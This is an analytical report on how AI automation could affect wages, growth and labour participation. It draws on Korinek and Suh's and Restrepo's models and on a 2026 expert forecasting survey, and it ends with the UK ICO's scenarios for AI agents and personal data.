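If the share of tasks that machines can do rises to 70% and nobody builds more machines, output grows by 19% but the wage falls by 17%. Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It lets plentiful capital do more of the work, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labor. The second effect outweighs the first once enough tasks are automated. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage would peak when machines could do about 58% of tasks, so this economy starts just past the peak.

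Wages can fall suddenly. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and σ is 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Someone watching only wages would see no warning of the drop.

The third column shows that, near full automation, the capital needed to protect the wage roughly doubles each time the human-only share halves. The pace of automation therefore matters, because capital has to grow at least as fast as that share shrinks.

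### Task complexity with and without a limit

In the unlimited case, Korinek and Suh assume that complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has an infinitely long tail of ever more complex tasks. The human-only share then shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero. Whether wages keep rising depends on that percentage and on how fast capital can grow, which in the long run is

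(A − ρ − δ) / η

a year. Here ρ is households' impatience (0.04), δ is the rate at which capital wears out (0.1) and η is how strongly households prefer steady consumption (2). The result is 18%. If the human-only share shrinks by more than 18% a year, the wage eventually falls to A. If it shrinks by less than 9%, wages grow at twice the rate of automation and labour keeps a stable share of income.

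Between 9% and 18%, wages rise for ever, but more slowly than output. At 15%, for instance, wages grow by 6% a year and output by 18%, so labour's share of income tends to zero while workers get richer. (Korinek and Suh's proposition says that the share tends to one, but the derivation in their appendix gives zero.)

An unlimited supply of complex tasks therefore protects wages only if the tail of the complexity distribution is thick, meaning that many tasks remain far above the automation frontier. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh instead say that automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly". The two conditions are equivalent here because only the rate at which human-only tasks disappear matters.

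The 18% figure depends on households saving 56% of output, a very high rate. If they saved 30%, capital would grow by only 5% a year, and much slower automation would be enough to lower wages.

If complexity has a limit, the frontier eventually passes it and machines can do every task. The wage is then A, however much people have saved. In the last column of the table, the eventual wage keeps rising as automation approaches 100%, then drops abruptly to 0.50 at 100%. Whether workers get the best or the worst outcome therefore depends on whether machines can do the most complex few per cent of tasks, which economists know least about.

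### The simulated scenarios

In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year, wages rise nearly as fast, and AGI never arrives.

Korinek and Suh took the dates for their two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do all tasks after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before full automation. The automated share of tasks rises by the same amount each year, so the share only humans can do shrinks by a growing percentage, which passes 18% in about the fifteenth year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In both scenarios, output eventually grows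 by 18% a year, while the wage stays at 0.50, 64% below its starting level.

The fourth scenario is a "bout of automation". AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, for example most cognitive work, but leaves a long tail of tasks that are harder to automate. Wages collapse because the economy has too little capital for so many newly automated tasks. By about year nine, the economy has built enough capital for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to grow. Even a temporary collapse of that length could ruin many people who had debts or few savings.

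This scenario is the closest to a world in which AI can do all cognitive work but robots still perform poorly. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse permanently only if AI can do every task, including physical ones, although their introduction mentions only cognitive tasks when it defines AGI.

The frontier advances at a steady exponential rate in all four scenarios, and AGI arrives earlier in some because they assume fewer very complex tasks. Continued progress is enough to produce the wage collapse, without a take-off in capability.

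Workers in these simulations all have the same skills, but in an extension they differ in the most complex task they can do. Automation then reduces the pay of less skilled workers to A, one group after another, while a shrinking group of the most skilled earns more and more. In such an economy, the average wage could rise for years while most people's pay fell.

### Scarce materials and automated research

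In the basic model, capital can grow without limit because people can always build more machines. Korinek and Suh also consider a version in which production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10% of income. Each additional machine then adds less output than the one before, and households stop accumulating capital once its return has fallen to ρ + δ. Automation therefore eventually outpaces capital accumulation, whatever the distribution of complexity. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. The final wage equals ρ + δ, or 0.14 with the parameters above, compared with 0.50 without the fixed resource.

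Automated research works in the opposite direction. The scenarios above hold A constant, so automation is the only kind of technical progress. If machines also do research, A rises, and the wage rises with it because it never falls below A. Korinek and Suh show that growth becomes explosive, with output heading towards infinity in finite time, once

Γ > (1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)

Γ is the automated share of research tasks, and θ measures how much existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. If machines do 30% of research tasks and θ is zero, the explosion starts when they can do more than 70% of production tasks. If θ is −2, meaning discoveries get much harder as knowledge grows, the threshold rises to 90%. Wages explode along with output, but labour's share of income still falls.

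The proof requires simplifications, including a constant saving rate and capital that never wears out. Korinek and Suh expect scarce materials to eventually limit both production and research, but they did not combine the two extensions. Their model therefore does not show whether workers would gain or lose overall.

Research has a much smaller effect in a newer model, from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). In its most extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because research still needs physical work. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

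### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) describes a similar end state but is more optimistic about wages. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. To keep growing, the economy needs more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work. As computing power increases, firms automate all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people.

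If all work is bottleneck work, output tends towards

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human workers. This has the same form as Korinek and Suh's A × (K + L). Each worker earns the value of the computing power that would replace them. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. Supplementary work does not prevent this, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the computing power required.

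Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains at the upper estimate would perform 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of that total.

In both models, full automation drives labour's share of income towards zero, but wages remain positive. The outcome is less certain when automation is nearly complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive in that case if AI makes people productive enough at their remaining tasks, or if capital grows fast enough.

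Korinek and Suh seem to contradict Restrepo on the level of wages. In their model the wage falls by 64%, while Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. He argues that some workers could always move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before. In a competitive economy this move could not raise total output, so these workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

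The results differ because the starting points differ. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power and no automated tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is A both without automation and under full automation, so Restrepo's result holds there too. Wages are higher in between, when machines do part of the work and workers are scarce for the rest. Korinek and Suh start from that middle stage, which is where today's workers are.

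Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. They say that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. By Korinek and Suh's numbers, the no-AGI zone would not rescue them. Each worker would need 4.6 units of capital to produce as they do now. After full automation a unit of capital earns 0.50, so its owners would charge 2.30 for those units, more than the 2.14 that each worker produces. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources.

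His account of the transition is also closer to Korinek and Suh's than his main result suggests. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly. But if computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, workers lose their premium abruptly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

The models also differ in a way that affects the size of the fall. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital matches one worker as soon as a task can be automated. Restrepo allows some skills to take far more computing power to replicate than others, and people with those skills earn correspondingly more. The 64% fall therefore depends partly on how much capital the model assumes it takes to replace a worker, which nobody has measured for most work.

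The two models also differ on explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, growth is faster when AI does research, but it remains steady. If computing power grows at a rate g, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), which is twice g when β is 1. He assumes that the growth of computing power doesn't depend on the size of the economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, a richer economy can build more capital, which produces more research and makes the economy richer still.

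### What supports each distribution

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives reasons for both distributions. Unlimited complexity fits experience since the Industrial Revolution, as machines have taken over simple tasks and people have moved to more complex ones. Limited complexity fits the view of the brain as a computing device with finite capacity.

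We cannot tell from history whether there is a limit, because the past would look the same either way as long as the frontier was below it. The argument from the brain is better evidence that a limit exists, but it does not show how close the limit is. If the frontier took 200 years to reach the limit, wages would be the same for decades as if there were no limit. The dates in the simulations come from one expert's prediction, and no estimate of the complexity of real jobs supports them.

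METR's time horizons suggest that the frontier of what AI can do is advancing quickly, but they do not show how much of the economy's work is still beyond it.

People might also keep some work for themselves even if machines could do it. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and Thompson and colleagues add athletes, since spectators want to watch human effort. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would have the same effect as a tail of unautomated tasks that never runs out. Restrepo doubts that the preference is strong, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best treatment because it lacked a human touch. His example is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport, where people pay for the human effort itself.

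Korinek gave business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in 5 years each a probability of more than 10%, which leaves up to 70% for other outcomes.

A newer model by Korinek and colleagues avoids the problem of the tail by assuming that AI affects 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030. They assign no probabilities to these scenarios and limit AI to cognitive work. Wages still depend on whether capital keeps pace with automation. In the middle scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 1.9% higher than it would be without AI, and it would be 5.5% higher if capital adjusted fully. If capital responded weakly enough, the average wage would be lower than without AI.

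*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead models machine productivity as depending on the data the economy accumulates, and finds that wages stagnate in the long run when tasks are complements. In that case, a thick tail of work still done by humans might keep wages from collapsing but not make them grow.

### What a plateau would look like

Korinek says that AI progress may plateau, but neither he nor Korinek and Suh simulate a plateau. In Korinek and Suh's model, it would mean that the frontier stops and Φ stays constant. If Φ stayed at its initial 60.8%, households would add about 10% to the capital stock, the wage would rise from 1.40 to 1.50, and growth would then end, only because the basic model has no technical progress except automation. With ordinary improvements in A, wages would keep growing.

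If the automated share jumped to 80% and stayed there, the wage would first drop to 0.62 and later climb to 4.16 as firms and households built more capital. Low wages a few years after a burst of progress could therefore be temporary, but they could also be the beginning of full automation. A government would have to judge which was happening before it could tell from wage data.

Progress in automation could also stop because computing becomes too expensive. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If costs fall too slowly, firms may keep people in jobs that AI is technically able to do, and adoption would level off while AI capability kept advancing.

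A government could produce a similar result deliberately by limiting automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that wages grow fastest if the human-only share shrinks by no more than 9% a year. In the 20-year AGI scenario, this limit takes effect after year 14, and wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible. Workers could be better off with full automation than with the limit, provided that the owners of the machines agree to share the extra output with them.

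## Forecasts by economists and AI experts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and forecast the American economy under each.

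Of the economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology, and two took part as well-known economists. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in industry and 25 in policy research. The survey took about eight hours, and 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. Karger and colleagues later excluded some of these because they did not meet the criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which made little difference. They did not weight the other groups' answers.

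### The three scenarios, task by task

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030.

| Task | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student; rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer does better |
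| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside human staff | Could replace nearly all the staff | No human agent does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels, and the contracts to sell them |
| Management | Errands of up to an hour | Projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Runs a film studio like a very good chief executive |
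| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robo-taxis go wherever human drivers can | Far safer than people, and can go off-road |
| Housework | Makes coffee and loads dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Does the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Works in any home in the world and repairs the plumbing |
| Factory work | Repetitive precision tasks | Switches tasks without much reprogramming | All tasks, including the most dexterous |

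A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as the professionals who do the work and costs no more than they do. Respondents also read that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep a capability out of use. Unlike Barr's scenarios, these specify only capability and leave respondents to judge adoption themselves.

The "2030" forecasts cover growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and participation at the start of 2030, but AI does not have to reach the level described until the end of that year. In the rapid scenario, AI could gain many of its abilities during 2030, too late to affect the "2030" figures. This alone is a reason to expect small differences between the scenarios at that date.

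### How likely each scenario seemed

| Group (average) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Respondents estimated the chance that each scenario would get the most votes from a panel of experts asked at the end of 2030 which one best matched AI progress overall. The panel might choose the moderate scenario if AI wrote software as well as in the rapid scenario but robots were still as clumsy as in the slow one.

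Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Respondents had seen an earlier survey in which experts expected such a panel to split 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid, which may have influenced their answers, especially for the moderate scenario.

Opinion may have shifted while the survey was running. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions a different set of experts every month, used the same scenarios. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Some of the difference could come from who took part. But Todd scored earlier forecasts and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress, which is another reason to suspect that 14% was too low.

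### The coding definitions and the software of 2026

Software is the easiest part of the scenarios to check. By November 2026 the best models could complete about half of METR's tasks that take a person 40 hours. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve, with b equal to 1, they would complete about 83% of 8-hour tasks, compared with the half that the slow scenario requires.

The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs of up to five days. If "almost all" means 90%, the time horizon would have to be about 360 hours, nine times as long as in November. Reaching that would take about 11 months if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, or 22 months if it doubled every seven months. In both cases, it would get there more than two years before the end of 2030.

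Some projects in 2026 were far larger than a five-day job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved the Bun software project, about 535,000 lines of code, to the Rust programming language in 11 days. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (November 2026) reported that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

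These rewrites show that AI can do very large coding projects under supervision, but not that it can do almost all of the jobs clients offer. In a rewrite, agents can check their results against a working program, while a freelance client may have only a rough idea of what to build. Engineers are also more likely to publicise rewrites that succeed. AI did worse on less tidy work. For example, agents completed fewer than half of the short research tasks at OpenAI without help. If freelance jobs resemble those tasks, AI may not have met even the slow scenario's coding definition.

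The cost condition is also ambiguous. GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000, much less than the $600,000 that four engineers would have cost over a year at $150,000 each (an invented salary). But the definition literally compares AI's cost with one professional's salary for the same amount of time, which would be about $44,000 for three and a half months. GitHub's project would fail that test. Members of the 2030 panel could reasonably disagree about such a case.

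By late 2026, AI had probably passed the level that the slow scenario describes for well-specified software and was approaching the moderate scenario's level. The slow scenario's description of research also looks dated, since AI solved famous open problems in mathematics that year. The slow scenario could still be the best match in 2030, but mainly if robots and everyday office work lag far behind. The 39% chance that economists gave it now looks too high. Their conditional forecasts are less affected, because each one assumes that its scenario comes true.

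### What economists expect in each scenario

The table gives the economists' median forecasts, with 80% ranges in brackets. Each range runs from the median of their 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only in the rapid scenario and in the overall forecast, which reflects each person's own view of how AI will progress.

| Outcome | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
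|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Total factor productivity growth a year, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Total factor productivity growth a year, 2045–2049 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) |
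| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

For comparison, GDP had recently grown by about 2.4% a year and total factor productivity by about 1%. Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

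The median forecasts for rapid progress are large changes, but each has a precedent. According to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the last decade in which American economic growth averaged more than 3.5% a year was 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. The economists also gave some probability to more extreme, less familiar outcomes. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual distributions, the probability of a participation rate below 45% in 2050 was about one in seven in the rapid scenario.

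Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. Labor force participation was 62% in February 2026, and respondents forecast that it would fall by 7 points by 2050 under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. "Lost jobs" is too narrow a description, because participation also falls when people become rich enough to stop working, as some respondents expected.

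Economists also expect the typical household to gain from faster progress. Their median forecast for inflation-adjusted household income in 2050 is about $92,000 under slow progress and $100,000 under rapid progress, even though workers' share of output falls from about 55% now to 45% in the rapid case. Unemployment reaches only 6%. These forecasts are very different from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Most of the economists evidently did not take rapid progress to mean full automation of the economy.

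The overall growth forecast is close to what the scenarios imply. Weighting each growth forecast for 2025–2029 by the average probability of its scenario gives 2.5%. If a reader instead puts the chances at 10% slow, 50% moderate and 40% rapid, the same calculation gives 2.8%. Those odds also lower the result for participation in 2050 from 57.6% to 56.4%, a difference of about three million people. This large shift in odds has a modest effect on the forecasts because the economists expected the three scenarios to have fairly similar effects.

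### How the other groups differ

These are the other groups' median forecasts for 2050, with 80% ranges for the rapid scenario. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049.

| Group | Growth: slow | Growth: rapid | Participation: slow | Participation: rapid | Top 10% wealth: slow | Top 10% wealth: rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2.6% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 59.7% | 54.0% (45.7–61.3) | 74.0% | 80.1% (70.0–90.0) |
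| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 59.1% | 54.6% (46.8–63.0) | 72.2% | 75.0% (65.0–85.0) |
| Public | 2.2% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 60.0% | 58.0% (53.3–62.5) | 73.5% | 80.0% (73.0–85.3) |

AI experts expect the most growth from rapid progress, and the public expects the smallest fall in labor force participation. The groups' forecasts are closer for 2025–2029, when they expect growth of 3.5% to 3.7% under rapid progress. All three groups expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.2% to 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. The abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario, but that figure combines economists with AI experts, and the median for economists alone is 3.5%.

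The AI experts may not be typical of their industry. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a critique by one of the survey's superforecasters, points out that only 30 of about 2,200 invited industry professionals took part. The blogger suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to spend a day on a questionnaire. Nobody has tested this, but with so few replies, the AI experts' median is weak evidence of what people at the leading companies believe.

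### Why respondents expected modest effects

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Several compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Generative AI assisted with about 3% of Americans' working hours in 2024. The economists' median forecast for the start of 2030 was 8% under slow progress and 24% under rapid progress, a scenario in which AI could soon outperform every bookkeeper and paralegal.

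Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to hold back growth. These pressures apply at any speed of AI progress, so they better explain why the forecasts are low in every scenario than why the scenarios are so close together. Shortages of energy, chips and data centres limit AI's effects more directly, because demand for all three will grow as AI becomes more capable. Power stations and factories take years to build, so these shortages matter much more for 2030 than for 2050.

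Some gains may also not appear in total factor productivity or GDP. If companies raise output by building data centres, economists count much of the gain as a return on extra capital, not as total factor productivity. One economist noted that many uses of ChatGPT are free and that AI could make services such as medical diagnosis cheaper, so GDP might rise little even if people were better off.

A few respondents thought rapid progress could lead to war, social collapse or human extinction. Some entered a 10th percentile of –100% for growth, meaning the end of the economy, though such answers don't show up in the medians.

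Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect small effects by 2030, but a less convincing one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost two decades to adopt AI that was already better than most workers. One economist argued that AI raises growth mainly while firms are adopting it, so a boom in the early 2040s could be over by 2045. The economy would then be much larger by 2050, even though its growth rate looked ordinary. The survey results cannot show whether respondents expected such a boom, because they forecast growth only for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Karger and colleagues estimate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but they assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two periods.

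### How Karger and colleagues divided the variance

Economists' growth forecasts could differ because they expect AI to progress differently, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, between these two explanations.

They first fitted a probability curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had no percentiles for slow and moderate progress, so they merged the two and worked out what each economist must have expected there. If M is the economist's overall average, m the average under rapid progress and p the probability of rapid progress, the average without it is

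(M − p × m) / (1 − p)

They dropped economists whose answers implied an impossible spread. They then pooled the remaining curves and split the total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|R)] + Var(E[Y|R])

Y is the outcome, and R records whether progress is rapid. The first term on the right is the average variance within scenarios. The second is the variance between scenarios, which is large if the average forecast changes a lot when progress is rapid. They then divided each term into individual uncertainty (the width of each person's own range) and disagreement between people.

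| Share of variance, economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Differences between scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts, and the share is almost the same for 2045–2049. Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement among economists makes up about 16% of the total, and nearly all of it is between those assuming the same scenario.

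Almost all of the 5% comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario would happen. Differences between economists account for only 0.3%. A summary quoted in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the 5% to disagreement about AI capabilities, which is not quite right.

The method could have attributed most of the variance to differences between scenarios. Karger and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6% to 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and are fairly sure of both forecasts. In that example, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios.

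### What a 5% share means

AI progress can have a large effect on growth and still account for a small share of the variance. In the economists' answers, rapid progress raises average growth by about one percentage point a year, which would be a large change for a rich country. It explains little of the spread mainly because the overall standard deviation is 1.5 points. A smaller reason is that the economists thought rapid progress unlikely. Even if its probability were 50%, with the same forecasts in each scenario, differences between scenarios would account for only about 8% of the variance.

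Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also lowers the figure, because the difference between them then counts as variance within a scenario. Keeping all three scenarios separate and using the economists' medians gives a share of 8% or 9%. The main result still holds, but the 5% figure is partly due to how Karger and colleagues grouped the scenarios.

They conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. The economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 only partly support this. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1% of the variance, with 10.5 percentage points from slow and moderate progress and 5.6 from rapid progress. Rapid progress contributes less because it is unlikely, but economists' average forecasts vary more in that scenario, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the others. The 16.1% also includes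 disagreement unrelated to AI, because two economists who differ about tariffs or immigration would give different growth forecasts in every scenario. Comparing how much each economist's forecast changed from slow to rapid progress would better isolate AI's effect.

The 2050 forecasts have a larger problem, because the scenarios specify what AI can do only at the end of 2030 and respondents had to make their own assumptions about the next 20 years. One economist expected every scenario to reach the rapid level by 2050. Another thought that AI's abilities in 2030 had little bearing on those in 2050 and that progress would level off at some point. A third saw a substantial chance of a take-off between 2030 and 2050 whatever happened by 2030. All three could agree about 2030 and still be forecasting the effects of very different technologies in 2050, but under this method their differences count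 as disagreement about economics.

This may help explain why Cunningham concluded instead that people disagree mainly about AI, not economics. Some of the published forecasts he compared assume far more capable AI than most of these respondents expected. Both findings could be correct for the people they cover. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel supports the survey's result for the near term, since its economists thought rapid progress twice as likely but gave the same overall growth forecast, 2.5%.

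The blogger Bayesian Investor doubts that most respondents thought the rapid scenario through, and suggests that others may have assumed progress would stop soon after 2030. In the panel's February survey, the blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, because AI and robots would replace most human labour during the 2030s even under moderate progress. The objection also applies to separating capability from adoption. If AI can found and run companies, its adoption does not depend on existing firms reorganising, and past adoption rates become a poor guide.

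The forecasts for occupations give this criticism some support. In the rapid scenario, no human bookkeeper, paralegal or scheduling assistant outperforms AI, yet the economists' median forecast is that business and analytical occupations will make up 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost exactly their share in 2025. Licensing rules or customers' preference for people could protect some of these jobs, but they are unlikely to protect nearly all of them for 20 years. The survey's web page also displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on it too heavily.

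None of this makes 32% growth likely. The blogger was the superforecaster most confident of rapid progress, and new companies run by AI would still need land, electricity and permits. But the 2050 medians are better evidence of what respondents thought about a loosely described future than of what would happen if the rapid scenario came true exactly as written.

### Retraining and basic income under rapid progress

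Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would affect the economy. One was a retraining program, funded by a 0.5% payroll tax, that would pay up to $25,000 a year for courses for people who leave jobs in industries at high risk of automation. In their overall forecast, economists expected it to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points and annual GDP growth by 0.1 points. Under rapid progress, they expected it to raise participation by 1 point, or about 2.8 million people, and annual growth by 0.2 points.

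In both cases, their median forecast was that a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, funded by a 15% value-added tax, would lower participation by 2 percentage points and have no effect on growth. Most thought that some people would choose to work less. One economist argued that the payment would discourage work less in a world made much richer by AI, and others thought it could prevent serious unrest, but the medians do not reflect these arguments.

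Retraining was supported by 72% of economists. Basic income had less support among economists (37%) than among the public (48%). Respondents gave these opinions without assuming any scenario, so the survey does not show whether rapid progress would change them. Many, however, expected rapid progress to make new policies more likely in the long run, especially basic income.

Economists' confidence in retraining may not hold if AI progresses faster. Forecast participation in 2030 is 2.2 points lower under rapid than under slow progress, and the expected gain from retraining would offset less than half of that difference. Several economists also doubted that people could learn new skills as fast as AI acquired them. If they are right, the benefit of retraining would shrink under rapid progress, where the median economist expected it to double.

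## The UK privacy regulator's four scenarios for AI agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's independent data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026 with scenarios that varied both AI capability and adoption, whereas Karger and colleagues varied only capability. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as databases, a memory or a payment system, so that it can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The ICO looked two to five years ahead, to between 2028 and 2031. It focused on how agents would affect personal information and left out job losses, competition and environmental effects.

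### How the ICO built its grid

Analysts build a two-axis grid by picking two uncertain factors, describing a low and a high end for each, and writing a scenario for each of the four combinations. Under the ICO's *Annex I*, both ends of each factor must be plausible, each factor must matter to the regulator's work, and the two factors should not be strongly correlated, because two of the four combinations would then hardly ever occur.

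The ICO interviewed academics, companies and interest groups, and listed more than 20 possible factors. Staff narrowed these to three: the capability of agents, their adoption, and the diversity of the market. They drafted four scenarios for each pair of factors, compared the results and kept capability and adoption.

The ICO chose capability because its interviewees called agents inevitable but also described serious technical barriers, and because capability affects how a regulator should respond. It chose adoption because that determines how often the regulator has to deal with agents. Wide adoption is far from certain, and the ICO's *Annex II* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by 2027.

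Because the ICO dropped market diversity as a factor, its grid cannot show what difference open-weight models make, although they account for much of the misuse in the UK government's scenarios. The two remaining factors, capability and adoption, are also less independent than the method requires. The Government Office for Science expects more capable AI to be more widely adopted, and the ICO itself attributes low adoption in one scenario to weak agents. Weak agents with high adoption and strong agents with low adoption are both plausible but need extra causes, so the four scenarios are probably not equally likely.

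### The harms in each scenario

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* names the four combinations as follows.

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| High adoption | Just good enough to be everywhere | Ubiquitous agents |
| Low adoption | Scarce, simple agents | Agents in waiting |

At the low end of capability, agents are little better than the chatbots and automated decision tools that existed when the scenarios were written, and they fail unpredictably. This is close to a plateau in capability, which none of the UK government's five scenarios includes. At the high end, agents solve harder problems in more settings, with more autonomy and fewer mistakes.

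In one of the ICO's examples of a future use, a shopping agent helps someone make a large purchase. It checks with their bank or household-finance agent whether they can afford the purchase this month, waits for a sale, negotiates with the seller and perhaps looks for credit. *AI’ll get that!* (2026), the ICO's announcement of the report, said personal shopping agents could arrive within five years. The ICO did not follow the example through the four scenarios, but its descriptions of them suggest what could go wrong in each if the purchase were, say, a washing machine.

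In the "Scarce, simple agents" scenario, people use agents rarely and mostly for low-risk tasks. Someone checks the results, and each agent can reach only a few databases, so mistakes do not spread far. The remaining harm comes from people who give an agent work it cannot do reliably, including employees who use one without permission. The shopping agent produces a list of washing machines, and the buyer picks one and pays for it. The agent might send the buyer's address to the wrong shop, but it has no access to their bank account.

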